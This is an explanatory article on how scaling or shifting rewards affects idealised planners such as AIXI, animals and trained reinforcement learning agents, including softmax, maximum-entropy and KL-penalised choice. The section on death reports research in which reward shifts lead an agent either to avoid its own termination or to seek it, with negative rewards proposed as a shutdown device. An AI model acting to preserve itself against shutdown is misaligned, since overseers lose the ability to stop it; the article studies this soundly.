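# Why reward scale matters for agent behaviour: idealised utility maximisers, animals and trained AI systems

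## The observation and the terms it uses

Reward scale is the overall size of the rewards an agent receives. The agent may be a computer program rewarded with numbers, or an animal or person rewarded with things such as food or money. Decision theorists, who study rational choice mathematically, treat the scale as a convention, like the choice between metres and feet. Experimental psychologists vary the amount of food in a reward to see how an animal's behaviour changes. For engineers, reward scale is a practical setting in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error using numerical scores for their results.

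A planner is a program that works out where each course of action would lead and takes the one with the highest expected total reward. AIXI, a mathematical model of such an agent with unlimited computing power, is the extreme case. If a designer sets a planner's reward at 3 for a parcel that arrives on time and 1 for a parcel that arrives late, then doubles these to 6 and 2, the planner delivers parcels exactly as before, because the value of every plan doubles and their ranking stays the same.

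A hungry pigeon pecks at a lit disc on the wall of its cage and gets three seconds at a tray of grain. If the experimenter increases this to six seconds, most people would expect the pigeon's behaviour to change. It might peck faster, or stop pecking a second disc that it used to peck as well. People often say that animals respond roughly in proportion to the reward they get, so that twice the grain produces twice the behaviour.

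The planner's indifference to reward scale is convenient for someone designing an agent. Rewarding success with 1 or with 1,000 describes the same goal, provided every other reward grows by the same factor, so the designer can use either. The choice matters if anything besides the ranking of plans depends on the numbers. According to *Achieving Scale-Invariant Reinforcement Learning Performance with Reward Range Normalization*, the performance of standard reinforcement learning algorithms does depend on the scale of the rewards. Changing the units could therefore make a trained agent worse.

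The difference also matters when trying to work out what a finished agent wants. A reward of 100 may be evidence of a stronger drive than a reward of 10, but only if behaviour depends on reward scale. Feelings raise a further puzzle, since it seems meaningful to imagine all of one's pleasures and pains being twice as strong, but nothing in a planner's behaviour corresponds to such a doubling.

### Reward, return, policy, utility and reinforcement

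A *reward* is a number that an agent receives after acting or, for an animal, a thing such as food. In lecture slides on reinforcement learning, Knox gives the example of a program that plays a board game and receives 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. Rewards can also be negative. In Knox's other example, a program crosses a grid of cells and receives −1 for every step.

The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards given less weight. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, a reward of 10 now and another 10 one step later give a return of 19.

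A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. "Peck when the disc is green, otherwise wait" is a policy.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected number. Suppose a person likes tea best and water least, and is indifferent between having coffee for certain and tossing a coin for tea or water. Utilities of 2 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for water fit those preferences, and so do 200, 100 and 0.

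*Reinforcement* is the process by which the consequence of an action makes that action more or less likely later. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting down will sit down more often. (Psychologists usually keep the word for increases and speak of punishment where behaviour declines. The wider sense is handier when the rewards are numbers that can fall on either side of zero.)

Utility corresponds to return rather than to reward. Knox's slides include a table of equivalent terms from neighbouring fields, which lists utility and the "fitness" of evolutionary algorithms as equivalents of return. In the column for reward, the table gives negative cost for motion planning and control theory, but nothing for utility theory. A utility function in this sense scores a whole outcome, which for an agent that acts over time means a whole history, whereas a reward arrives at one moment within that history.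 Doubling a utility function therefore corresponds to doubling all of an agent's rewards, not just one, because that doubles the return of every history.

### Two vocabularies that met in one word

The term "utility" comes from decision theory, where a theorist observes or imagines a person's choices, finds them consistent, and writes down numbers that reproduce them. Someone who prefers tea to coffee might be assigned 2 for tea and 1 for coffee, but they need not have any such quantities in their head. The numbers describe existing preferences and do not change them.

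The term "reinforcement" comes from the study of learning, where it refers to something that changes an animal. In experiments published in 1898, the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pressed a lever or pulled a loop, and timed their escapes. At first a cat scratched at the door and ceiling until it hit on the right movement by accident, but it got out faster over successive trials. Thorndike concluded that responses with a satisfying effect in a particular situation become more likely in that situation, and those with a discomforting effect become less likely. This principle is the law of effect. He used it to argue against writers such as George Romanes, who had collected anecdotes of animals thinking their way through problems. A cat can follow the law of effect by repeating what worked, without foreseeing anything.

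Later psychologists replaced "satisfying" with "reinforcing", because an observer cannot see satisfaction but can see whether a behaviour becomes more frequent. But if a reinforcer is defined as whatever makes the preceding behaviour more frequent, the law of effect is close to a tautology, and no experiment could count against it. The law also predicts only the direction of a change, not its size, so it doesn't imply that six seconds of grain should have twice the effect of three. Predicting the size requires a quantitative law, which an experiment can refute. Psychologists have proposed several, and the best known is Richard Herrnstein's matching law.

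Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, took its name from psychology and much of its mathematics from the theory of optimal decisions. It uses the word "reward" for ideas from both, and reward has two functions in the field. First, it defines the goal. Knox describes a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that tries to learn behaviour that increases its long-term accumulation of reward, and reward in this sense is close to utility. Second, it drives learning. After each experience, the algorithm makes a small change to the program, and the size of that change often depends on the reward just received. A program that turned left and received a reward becomes somewhat more likely to turn left again, much like the cat with its lever.

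Rewards define which policies are best, and during training they also help determine how the program changes. Doubling every reward leaves the best policies the same, but it may well affect training. In a simple algorithm, each change to the program becomes twice as large, so a program halfway through training can behave differently from an otherwise identical one trained on the original rewards. Much of the confusion about reward scale comes from not distinguishing these two roles.

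### Scaling and shifting

People who say that the size of rewards is arbitrary usually have two operations in mind. *Scaling* multiplies all rewards by the same positive constant, and *shifting* adds the same constant to all of them. Behaviour is *scale-invariant* if scaling doesn't change it.

With only two possible rewards, the sizes give no information beyond their order, because scaling and shifting can turn any such pair into any other pair with the same order. For example, if the rewards are 10 for success and 5 for failure, subtracting 5 from each gives 5 and 0, multiplying by two fifths gives 2 and 0, and adding 3 gives 5 and 3.

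A third outcome changes this, because the ratio between the gaps in reward can now vary. In *3-reward (or more) reward functions*, an appendix to a doctoral thesis, Humphrys constructs a case with a best event, a good event and everything else. As an illustration, suppose the best event earns 3, the good event 1 and anything else 0. Action A brings nothing for four steps and then the best event on the fifth. Action B brings the good event on each of the first four steps and then nothing. All five steps count equally.

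| Change to the rewards | Best, good, other | Return from A | Return from B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 0 | 3 | 4 | B |
| All doubled (scaling) | 6, 2, 0 | 6 | 8 | B |
| Ten added to each (shifting) | 13, 11, 10 | 53 | 54 | B |
| Only the best reward doubled | 6, 1, 0 | 6 | 4 | A |

Scaling doubles both returns and the gap between them. Shifting adds 50 to both and leaves the gap at 1. Only the change in the last row alters the relative sizes of the rewards, and it reverses the choice. Humphrys compares multiplying rewards by a common factor to changing the "unit of measurement", and adds that the factor must be positive. Multiplying by −1 would turn the best action into the worst, and multiplying by zero would make all the returns equal.

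Shifting rewards can change the optimal policy, although the table makes it look harmless. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) states that neither scaling nor shifting changes the optimal policy in optimal control. This holds generally for scaling. It holds for shifting when every policy collects the same number of rewards, as in a single choice between two options or a task that never ends. In Knox's grid, the number of rewards depends on the route. At −1 per step, a six-step route to the goal has a return of −6 and a ten-step route has −10, so the program should take the shorter one. Doubling the rewards changes the returns to −12 and −20, and the shorter route is still better. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the ten-step route beats the six-step route, and never reaching the goal is best. When an agent's actions determine how long the rewards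 continue, adding a constant rewards or penalises it for continuing.

Scaling an agent's rewards can also have visible effects when those rewards compete with another agent's. Humphrys works with W-learning, a scheme in which several learning programs share one body and bid for control of it. Each has a W-value, roughly how much it would lose if another program chose the action. Multiplying one program's rewards by a constant doesn't change which actions it recommends, but its W-values grow or shrink with the constant. With larger rewards, it can outbid programs that used to outbid it. An observer who watched only the shared body would see its behaviour change and might conclude that the program had acquired new preferences.

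### "Proportional" as a claim to test

The claim about the planner is mathematical, but the claim about the pigeon is empirical, and it is vague until we specify which response is supposed to be proportional to what. The reward is fairly easy to define as *reward magnitude*, the physical amount of a reward, such as seconds of access to grain. This differs from the reward's utility, since a second helping may be worth less to the bird than the first. The response is harder to define. It could be the number of pecks per minute, the share of pecks that goes to one of two discs, the effort the bird will put in before it gives up, or the speed at which it learns to peck. A larger reward might increase one of these without changing another.

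Strict proportionality also cannot hold over a wide range of reward sizes. If a pigeon makes 40 pecks a minute for three seconds of grain, it should make 80 for six seconds, 160 for twelve and 640 for forty-eight. At some point in that series, the bird will be unable to peck faster or will no longer be hungry enough to try. At most, the claim could be a fair approximation over some middle range, and experiments would have to show whether such a range exists.

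Neuroscience News reports that scientists long assumed learning speed depends mainly on how often a learner tries and succeeds, not on the size of the reward. Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in the United States, have since found that bigger rewards can make learning faster. The older view fitted the usual experimental practice, which is to keep each reward small so that the animal will go on working through many trials. Much of what psychologists know about reward and learning therefore comes from small rewards and is a poor guide to the effects of large ones.

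A second reason for doubt is that, according to *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, research indicates that how humans and other animals represent a reward depends on the value of the other options available. A reward of 10 may count as high beside a 5 and low beside a 20. If that dependence were complete, doubling every option would leave the representation unchanged, and the animal would look as indifferent to scale as the planner, though for a different reason. Doubling only one option would still change a great deal, so two experimenters could both "double the reward" for the same pigeon and report quite different results.

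## Why multiplying a utility function changes nothing

An observer who sees someone choose tea over coffee, and coffee over milk, learns the order of that person's preferences but not how far apart they are. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit the choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" concluded that utility numbers carry no information beyond their order. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that this conclusion seriously threatened the idea of maximising expected utility. An expected utility is an average, so it depends on the sizes of the numbers being averaged. If any numbers in the right order are allowed, a theorist can pick ones that reverse the choice between two gambles.

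Frank Ramsey found a way to measure utility from people's choices between gambles in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. We can arbitrarily assign milk a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1, then offer someone a choice between coffee for certain and a gamble that gives tea with probability p and milk otherwise. The gamble has an expected utility of p, so the utility of coffee is the value of p at which the person is indifferent. If they are indifferent when p is 0.2, coffee has a utility of 0.2. The method also works for utilities outside the range from 0 to 1. If someone is indifferent between tea for certain and an even chance of champagne or milk, champagne must have a utility of 2 for them.

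This only works for people whose preferences are orderly. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, list four conditions:

- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two gambles, if only to call them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
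- *Independence*: mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, does not change which of them is better.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, for anyone who meets these conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all gambles in the same order as the person does. They also proved that any two such functions, U and U′, are related by U′ = aU + b, where a is positive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls the function "unique up to positive affine transformation", meaning that the person's preferences determine everything about it except its scale and zero point.

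No set of gambles can settle the scale of a utility function. If U′ = aU + b, where a is positive, the expected value of U′ for any gamble is a times the expected value of U, plus b, because the probabilities in a gamble add up to 1. Both functions therefore rank all gambles the same way, and two people described by U and U′ would make identical choices. Once the theorist has picked a zero and a unit, the indifference points determine every other number.

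Temperature scales used to be arbitrary in the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so "twice as hot" means nothing on either scale, but the larger of two temperature differences is the same on both. *Utility function*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, makes the corresponding point about utilities with an example in which the step from vanilla to chocolate ice cream is 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla. Utilities of 0, 5 and 8 for no ice cream, vanilla and chocolate fit this description, and so do 0, 10 and 16.

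### A gamble, doubled

Suppose an agent can either have an outcome with utility 1.8 for certain or toss a coin for outcomes with utilities 4 and 0. The coin toss has an expected utility of 2, so the agent takes it. If all the utilities are doubled, the agent still takes the toss, which now has an expected utility of 4 against a certain 3.6. The margin has grown from 0.2 to 0.4, but its size doesn't matter to an agent that always takes the option with the higher expected utility. (It does matter under softmax choice, where a larger margin makes the agent more likely to choose the better option.) Before and after the doubling, the agent would prefer the certain outcome only if its utility were more than half that of the large prize.

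A change that keeps only the order of the utilities can still alter the agent's choices. Taking square roots turns 4 into 2 and 1.8 into about 1.34, which gives the coin toss an expected utility of 1, so the agent now prefers the certain outcome. For the same reason, doubling utilities differs from doubling prizes. A second thousand pounds, like the pigeon's second helping of grain, may add less utility than the first, so we can't use the theorem to predict what someone will choose when sums of money double.

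### How AIXI chooses

The outcomes in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can be whole histories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add the condition that, roughly, the agent's preferences about what happens next do not depend on what has already happened, even when gambles are involved. They show that the utility of a history is then the sum of a reward for each of its steps.

AIXI maximises such a sum. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines AIXI in stages, starting with a cycle in which the agent acts and the environment returns a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. The agent then chooses its next action based on the whole history so far, and the cycle repeats.

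An agent that knew how its environment worked, or at least knew the probabilities if the environment was random, could choose actions like any other planner. Hutter calls this agent AIμ, where μ is the true environment.

AIXI does not know the true environment, so it uses a weighted mixture, written ξ, of all the environments that a computer program could generate. Simpler environments start with more weight. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long starts with a weight of 2 to the power −K, so one that needs ten more bits than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. As percepts arrive, environments that predicted them badly lose weight to those that predicted them well. At each step, AIXI takes the first action of the policy with the highest expected total reward under the mixture, although no computer could run this procedure.

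The proof that scaling makes no difference is short. Let V(π) be the expected total reward of policy π. To calculate it, take every time step t and every possible history up to t, multiply the reward rₜ by its discount weight γₜ and by the probability of that history under the mixture, and add up the results. Now multiply every reward by a positive number c:

V′(π) = Σ γₜ · (c · rₜ) · ξ(history | π) = c · Σ γₜ · rₜ · ξ(history | π) = c · V(π)

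V′(π₁) > V′(π₂) exactly when V(π₁) > V(π₂)

The policy with the highest value before the change still has the highest value after it. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* proves the corresponding result for ordinary planners from the same two facts, that constants pass through an expectation and that multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change which option is largest.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) points out that AIXI is not uniquely defined, because several policies can tie for best. Scaling the rewards leaves the set of best policies unchanged, so AIXI acts exactly as before as long as it breaks ties by a rule that ignores the size of the rewards, such as taking the first action in alphabetical order.

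### Shifting rewards is different from shifting utility

Adding a constant b to a utility function raises the utility of every history by b, whereas adding b to every reward adds it once for each reward in the history. This is why a bonus of 2 per step made the slow route through Knox's grid better than the fast one.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) gives the exact effect of scaling and shifting rewards in tasks that never end. If γ is the factor by which each step of delay multiplies a reward's value, and Q is the value of an action assuming the best behaviour afterwards, then multiplying every reward by c and adding b changes Q to cQ + b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises the value of every action by 10, so their order stays the same. An episode that ends after three steps would gain only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If an agent could either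 stop after three steps or carry on for ever, adding 1 to every reward would therefore shift the comparison by 7.29 in favour of carrying on.

A technique called potential shaping can shift every return by the same amount, even when episodes differ in length. The designer gives each state a number, called its potential. At every step the agent receives an extra reward equal to the potential of the state it enters, discounted by one step, minus the potential of the state it leaves. When the rewards are added up, the potentials along the way cancel, and only the potential of the starting state remains. Every return therefore shifts by the same amount if all the starting states have the same potential, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

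A constant bonus in an endless task is a form of potential shaping. If every state has a potential of −10 and γ = 0.9, shaping adds −9 + 10 = 1 to the reward at each step. If the episode can end, the final state needs a potential of 0 for shaping to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Shaping then adds 0 + 10 = 10 at the last step instead of 1, so the extra rewards are no longer a constant bonus.

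### Missing probability and death

AIXI has a version of the same problem, even though its definition contains no final state. Some programs in its mixture produce a few percepts and then nothing more. No algorithm can identify all such programs, because that would require solving the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop). Hutter's mixture therefore includes them, and its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. For example, the probabilities might be 0.7 for one percept and 0.2 for another, with the remaining 0.1 for no percept.

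Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating the missing 0.1 as the agent's chance of dying, which means it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that an agent maximising expected reward would behave in the same way if the missing probability led to a state with a reward of 0 for ever, since zeros add nothing to a sum. This 0 comes from the sum, not from the designer, so it stays at 0 when the designer changes all the other rewards.

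Suppose AIμ, which knows the true environment, can choose between an action that leads to certain death and one that brings a reward of 0.6 at every step. If the discount weights add up to 1, the two actions are worth 0 and 0.6, so the agent stays alive. Subtracting 1 from every reward moves the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Staying alive is then worth −0.4 and death is still worth 0, so the agent takes the fatal action. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that with non-negative rewards, AIμ avoids certain death as long as some action has a value other than 0, and that with negative rewards, it takes a fatal action whenever there is one.

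The paper's abstract describes this as a change under "positive linear transformations of the reward signal", which include both scaling and shifting, but only shifting causes the change. Multiplying the rewards by ten turns 0.6 into 6 and −0.4 into −4 while death stays at 0, so neither choice changes. The proof for AIXI also holds here because, unlike the argument that shifting is harmless, it doesn't assume that the probabilities add up to 1.

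AIXI is a less clear case than AIμ. As long as it survives, its estimate of the risk of death on the path it follows falls towards zero, however dangerous that path is, because the only evidence of the danger would be its own death, which it can't learn from. Its estimate for actions it has never tried can stay high. In one of the paper's examples, AIXI never jumps off a cliff, so it never learns whether the jump would kill it. The reward range should therefore matter mostly for untried actions. Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety device by leading an agent to shut itself down once it became capable of doing so, though they concede that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

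### Ignorance instead of death

A program that stops producing percepts might represent the agent's death, or it might just be a hypothesis that has run out of predictions. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death. Wyeth says in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post introducing the paper, that interpreting it as death has not been "sufficiently justified".

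Their alternative treats the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent considers every way of spreading that probability over the possible continuations, calculates a policy's expected utility under each, and uses the lowest. The mathematical tool for this is the Choquet integral, which extends the ordinary average to probabilities that don't add up to 1. If no reward is negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards, the worst continuation is 0 for ever, and the result is the same as on the death reading. With other reward ranges, the two readings can give different results.

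In one of the paper's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky action gives a reward of 2. Each time the agent takes the risky action, the percepts have a one-half chance of stopping before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 on the death reading. On the ignorance reading it is worth 4/3, because the lowest possible reward is 1 and so even the worst continuation gives 1 at every later step. Extending the example to other rewards gives the following values.

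| Change to the rewards | Safe, risky reward | Always safe | Always risky (death) | Always risky (ignorance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| All doubled | 2, 4 | 2 | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| One subtracted from each | 0, 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Three subtracted from each | −2, −1 | −2 | −1/3 | −5/3 |

On the death reading, the agent plays safe in the first two rows and takes the risk in the last two. Adding b to every reward adds b to the value of playing safe but only b/3 to the value of taking the risk, because the risky policy collects fewer rewards. Subtracting 1 from every reward is enough to make the agent switch to taking the risk, even though no reward becomes negative.

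On the ignorance reading, the agent takes the risk in every row. This follows from the definition, because each distribution adds up to 1, so shifting the rewards moves every expected return, including the lowest, by the same amount. An agent with rewards in [−1, 0] is also no longer attracted to death on this reading, because it treats an end to its percepts as a reward of −1 for ever, the worst possible outcome.

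That doesn't make the ignorance reading correct. Wyeth and Hutter say that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism, and they mention looking for a principled way to redistribute it among the available predictions. In this example, that would mean ignoring the danger and valuing the risky policy at 2. They also define AIXI more generally, so that the designer can assign a utility to every history, including those that break off. Adding b to all of those utilities changes no choices, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. The agent in the 2016 paper changed its behaviour because shifting its rewards did not shift the utility of immediate death.

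### Doubling the numbers in the percepts

The proof for AIXI multiplied rewards inside the agent's calculation and left its percepts unchanged. An engineer asked to double AIXI's rewards might instead change the percepts, by rewiring the input so that a 2 arrives wherever a 1 would have arrived before. These operations are distinct in Hutter's notation because the reward is a function of the percept, and the proof changes only that function.

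The difference is clearest for agents that have no reward input. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* describes a design that replaces the sum of rewards with a single utility for the whole sequence of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter's general definition also allows environments that send observations but no rewards. In these designs, doubling the utility function doesn't change anything the agent observes, so its beliefs stay the same and the proof applies directly.

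If we double the rewards fed into the original AIXI, an environment program in its mixture that used to print 1 must now print 2. A short routine that doubles each reward can do this, adding at most c bits to the program's length. A routine that halves rewards gives a similar limit in the other direction. If c is large enough to cover both routines, the initial weight of each environment can rise or fall by a factor of at most 2 to the power c, or 1,024 if c is ten.

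The definition of the weights doesn't guarantee that doubling the rewards changes every weight by the same factor. If all the weights did change by the same factor, that factor would cancel when policies are compared, as the doubling did. But an environment with rewards such as 0.5 and 1.5 has whole-number rewards after the doubling and might need a shorter program, while another might need a longer one. The mixture would then give slightly more weight to some environments and less to others, which could reverse a close decision. So AIXI's choices aren't guaranteed to stay the same, although this reasoning doesn't show that doubling ever changes them.

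The length of a program also depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Doubling the numbers in the percepts has the same effect on the weights as switching to a different machine. The engineer could undo the effect by switching to a machine that doubles every reward it prints. This would restore all the weights, and AIXI would act exactly as before.

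For pure prediction, the choice of machine matters fairly little. It changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, and the limit on the number of mistakes in predicting a computable sequence also changes by a constant. AIXI has no similar guarantee. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs machines that make it behave badly. One of them gives a large weight to an environment that looks normal while the agent follows a certain policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. AIXI then follows that policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from it, so it never finds out whether departing would really end its rewards.

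This problem can arise even when the constant is small. If the tiny reward is 1/1,000, programs for the ordinary machine need only ten extra bits to run on the bad one. But Leike and Hutter designed that machine to favour a particular policy. A routine that doubles numbers has no such bias, so its effect is probably slight. Experience would also correct part of the distortion, because AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges on the true value as it follows that policy. But a distortion in the initial weights can last indefinitely for actions AIXI never tries.

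All of this assumes that the rewards are doubled from the beginning. If the doubling starts halfway through AIXI's life, AIXI gives less weight to environments that predicted the old rewards, and it may attribute the increase to whatever it did just before. It could change its behaviour for that reason alone, even if every future reward is doubled and the best policy is unchanged. A pigeon that has been getting three seconds of grain and suddenly gets six is in a similar position.

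## Which decision rules notice the scale of reward

The proof that scaling leaves AIXI's behaviour unchanged relies on AIXI always taking the best option. But an agent can also pursue a goal by taking better options more often than worse ones, without always taking the best. If the size of the difference in reward affects how often the agent takes each option, doubling the rewards can change its behaviour.

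Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with values of 1 and 2, where the value Q of an option is the expected return from choosing it. It might use any of these four rules:

- *Exact maximisation*: always take the option with the highest Q.
- *Maximisation with random actions*: with a fixed probability ε, pick any option at random, and otherwise take the one with the highest Q. Engineers call this ε-greedy choice. If ε is 0.1, the agent takes the better of two options 95% of the time, because half of its random picks land on it too.
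- *Choice in proportion to value*: take option a with probability Q(a) / Σ Q(b), where the sum covers all the options.
- *Softmax choice*: take option a with probability exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x, and T is the temperature.

The table gives the percentage of choices that go to the better option, with ε = 0.1 and T = 1.

| Rule | Values 1 and 2 | Both doubled (2 and 4) | Ten added to both (11 and 12) |
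|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximisation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Maximisation with random actions | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Choice in proportion to value | 67% | 67% | 52% |
| Softmax choice | 73% | 88% | 73% |

Only the softmax agent responds to the doubling. The ε-greedy agent makes mistakes at the same rate whether they lose a little reward or a lot, so its choices depend only on the order of the values. Choice in proportion to value depends on the ratios between values, which doubling preserves. (This rule also breaks down if a value is negative.) Softmax choice depends on the differences between values, which double when the values do.

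An animal that divided its choices in proportion to value would be as indifferent to scale as a planner, because doubling every reward leaves the proportions unchanged. Herrnstein's matching law describes animals' choices in roughly these terms, which complicates the popular contrast between planners and animals. "Responding in proportion to reward" is ambiguous, however. It could mean that a pigeon pecks twice as much for twice the grain, or that it gives two thirds of its pecks to a disc that supplies two thirds of the grain. If all the grain doubles, the pecking doubles in the first case and stays the same in the second.

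Proportional choice is easily confused with softmax. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* cites studies of ants, bees, fish, ducks, pigeons and humans as evidence that animals choose each option with probability proportional to its utility, and calls this strategy equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a relative of softmax choice. But in the paper's equations, the probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the reward, which matches proportional choice only if the "reward" is the logarithm of the utility. Doubling every utility then adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to every reward, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

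### Doubling reward is halving temperature

With two options whose values differ by d, the softmax formula simplifies to

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

At a temperature of 1, if the two options' values differ by 1, the agent chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. Doubling the values makes the difference 2 and raises the probability to 1/(1 + 0.135), or 88%. The odds in favour of the better option rise from 2.7:1 to 7.4:1. Doubling the rewards always squares the odds in a choice between two options, so the response isn't proportional in this case either. If the values were ten times their original size, the agent would take the worse option about once in 22,000 choices. At a tenth of their original size, it would take the better one 52.5% of the time.

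Softmax uses the values only after dividing them by the temperature, T, so doubling the values has the same effect as halving T. An agent with values of 2 and 4 at a temperature of 2 behaves like one with values of 1 and 2 at a temperature of 1. As the temperature approaches zero, softmax becomes exact maximisation, so an exact maximiser has no temperature relative to which rewards could be large or small.

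Adding a constant c to every value multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the formula by exp(c/T), so the factor cancels, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves. The softmax agent in the table therefore still chooses the better option 73% of the time when its values are 11 and 12.

### When variety counts as a reward

The softmax agent described so far values its options as if it would act perfectly afterwards, then adds some randomness to its present choice. A maximum-entropy agent also takes its later randomness into account. It maximises the expected return plus T times the entropy of its choices, where entropy measures how spread out they are. Always taking the same action has an entropy of 0, and choosing evenly between two actions has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. The best policy is again a softmax, but the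 value of an action now includes T times the expected entropy of the choices that follow it.

Doubling the rewards can change which action this agent favours. Suppose going left leads to a single path with a reward of 1, and going right leads to a fork with two paths, each with a reward of 0.5. At a temperature of 1, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19, where 0.69 is the bonus for having two paths, so the agent goes left only 45% of the time. If we double the rewards, the bonus stays the same, so left is worth 2 and right is worth 1 + 0.69 = 1.69, and the agent goes left 58% of the time. An ordinary planner would go left in both cases.

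*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* explains the difference between scaling and shifting by treating the maximum-entropy agent as a player in a game. The agent chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result, given that an opponent will see the policy and then change the rewards. The opponent can only add bonuses. It assigns each action a probability q and a bonus of −ln q. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, it can lower one bonus only by raising another.

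In the paper's example, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1, and the maximum-entropy policy takes the better action 73% of the time. The opponent's most damaging bonuses are then 0.31 and 1.31, which bring both actions to 2.31. If the rewards double to 4 and 2 and the opponent's bonuses follow the same rule, the best policy takes the better action 88% of the time. To keep the policy at 73%, the bonuses would have to double too, which amounts to doubling the temperature.

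Adding a constant to the agent's rewards is harmless here, because it adds the same constant to all the rewards the opponent can replace them with. The proof assumes that every episode has the same number of steps, so it doesn't cover cases like Knox's grid.

### A penalty for changing habits

A similar result holds for an agent that pays for departing from a habit. Call the habit π₀, the reference policy. An agent with a KL penalty chooses a policy π to maximise

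E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[r] is the expected reward under π and β sets the price of departing from the habit. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the actions y that the agent takes under π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Developers use this kind of penalty in training language models, where y is a whole answer and π₀ is the model before training.

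Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, finds the best policy without any calculus. Start with a candidate:

p(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln Z + β ln(p(y)/π₀(y)). If we substitute this for the reward, the agent's objective becomes

β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ p)

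The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is best when π equals p, because the divergence is then zero. So the best policy is the candidate p, which is the reference policy with each action reweighted by exp(r/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by differentiating the objective, and describes the result as "exponentially tilting" the reference policy by the reward. If the reference policy gives every action the same probability, the formula is an ordinary softmax with temperature β. According to Dymetman, control theorists derived such policies in the 2000s, and researchers who train language models later rediscovered them largely independently.

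Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and that A earns a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1. With β = 1, B's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.27 while A's stays at 0.9, so the best policy gives B 23% of the time. Doubling the reward raises B's weight to 0.74 and its share to 45%. An exact maximiser would always give B, however small the reward. An answer that the reference policy never gives has a weight of 0, which no reward can raise.

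Doubling the reward also has the same effect as halving β, because

E[2r] − β · KL = 2 × (E[r] − (β/2) · KL)

and the 2 in front of the bracket doesn't change which policy is best. This agent doesn't contradict the theorem about utility functions. It maximises its whole objective exactly, and if we doubled both the reward and the penalty, it would act as before. Doubling the reward alone changes the size of one part of the objective relative to another, just as Humphrys's example did by doubling only the best of three rewards.

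### When thinking has a price

Some theorists derive the KL penalty from the resources needed to make decisions. An antelope that compared every possible escape route would probably be eaten before it finished. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat a decision as a change from default probabilities, which describe what the agent would do without thinking, to new ones, and they penalise the agent for the change.

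The effort a decision takes can be derived from three assumptions. The effort of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on how probable the remaining ones were, narrowing them down in two stages takes the same total effort as doing it all at once, and reaching a less probable result takes more. Only a logarithm meets these conditions. Picking one of eight equally likely escape routes takes 3 bits of information and picking one of 64 takes 6 bits, so the second decision takes twice as much effort. When the agent weighs this effort against expected utility, its objective has the same form as the one with the KL penalty, and its best policy is the default reweighted by exp(U/T), where U is the utility of each option.

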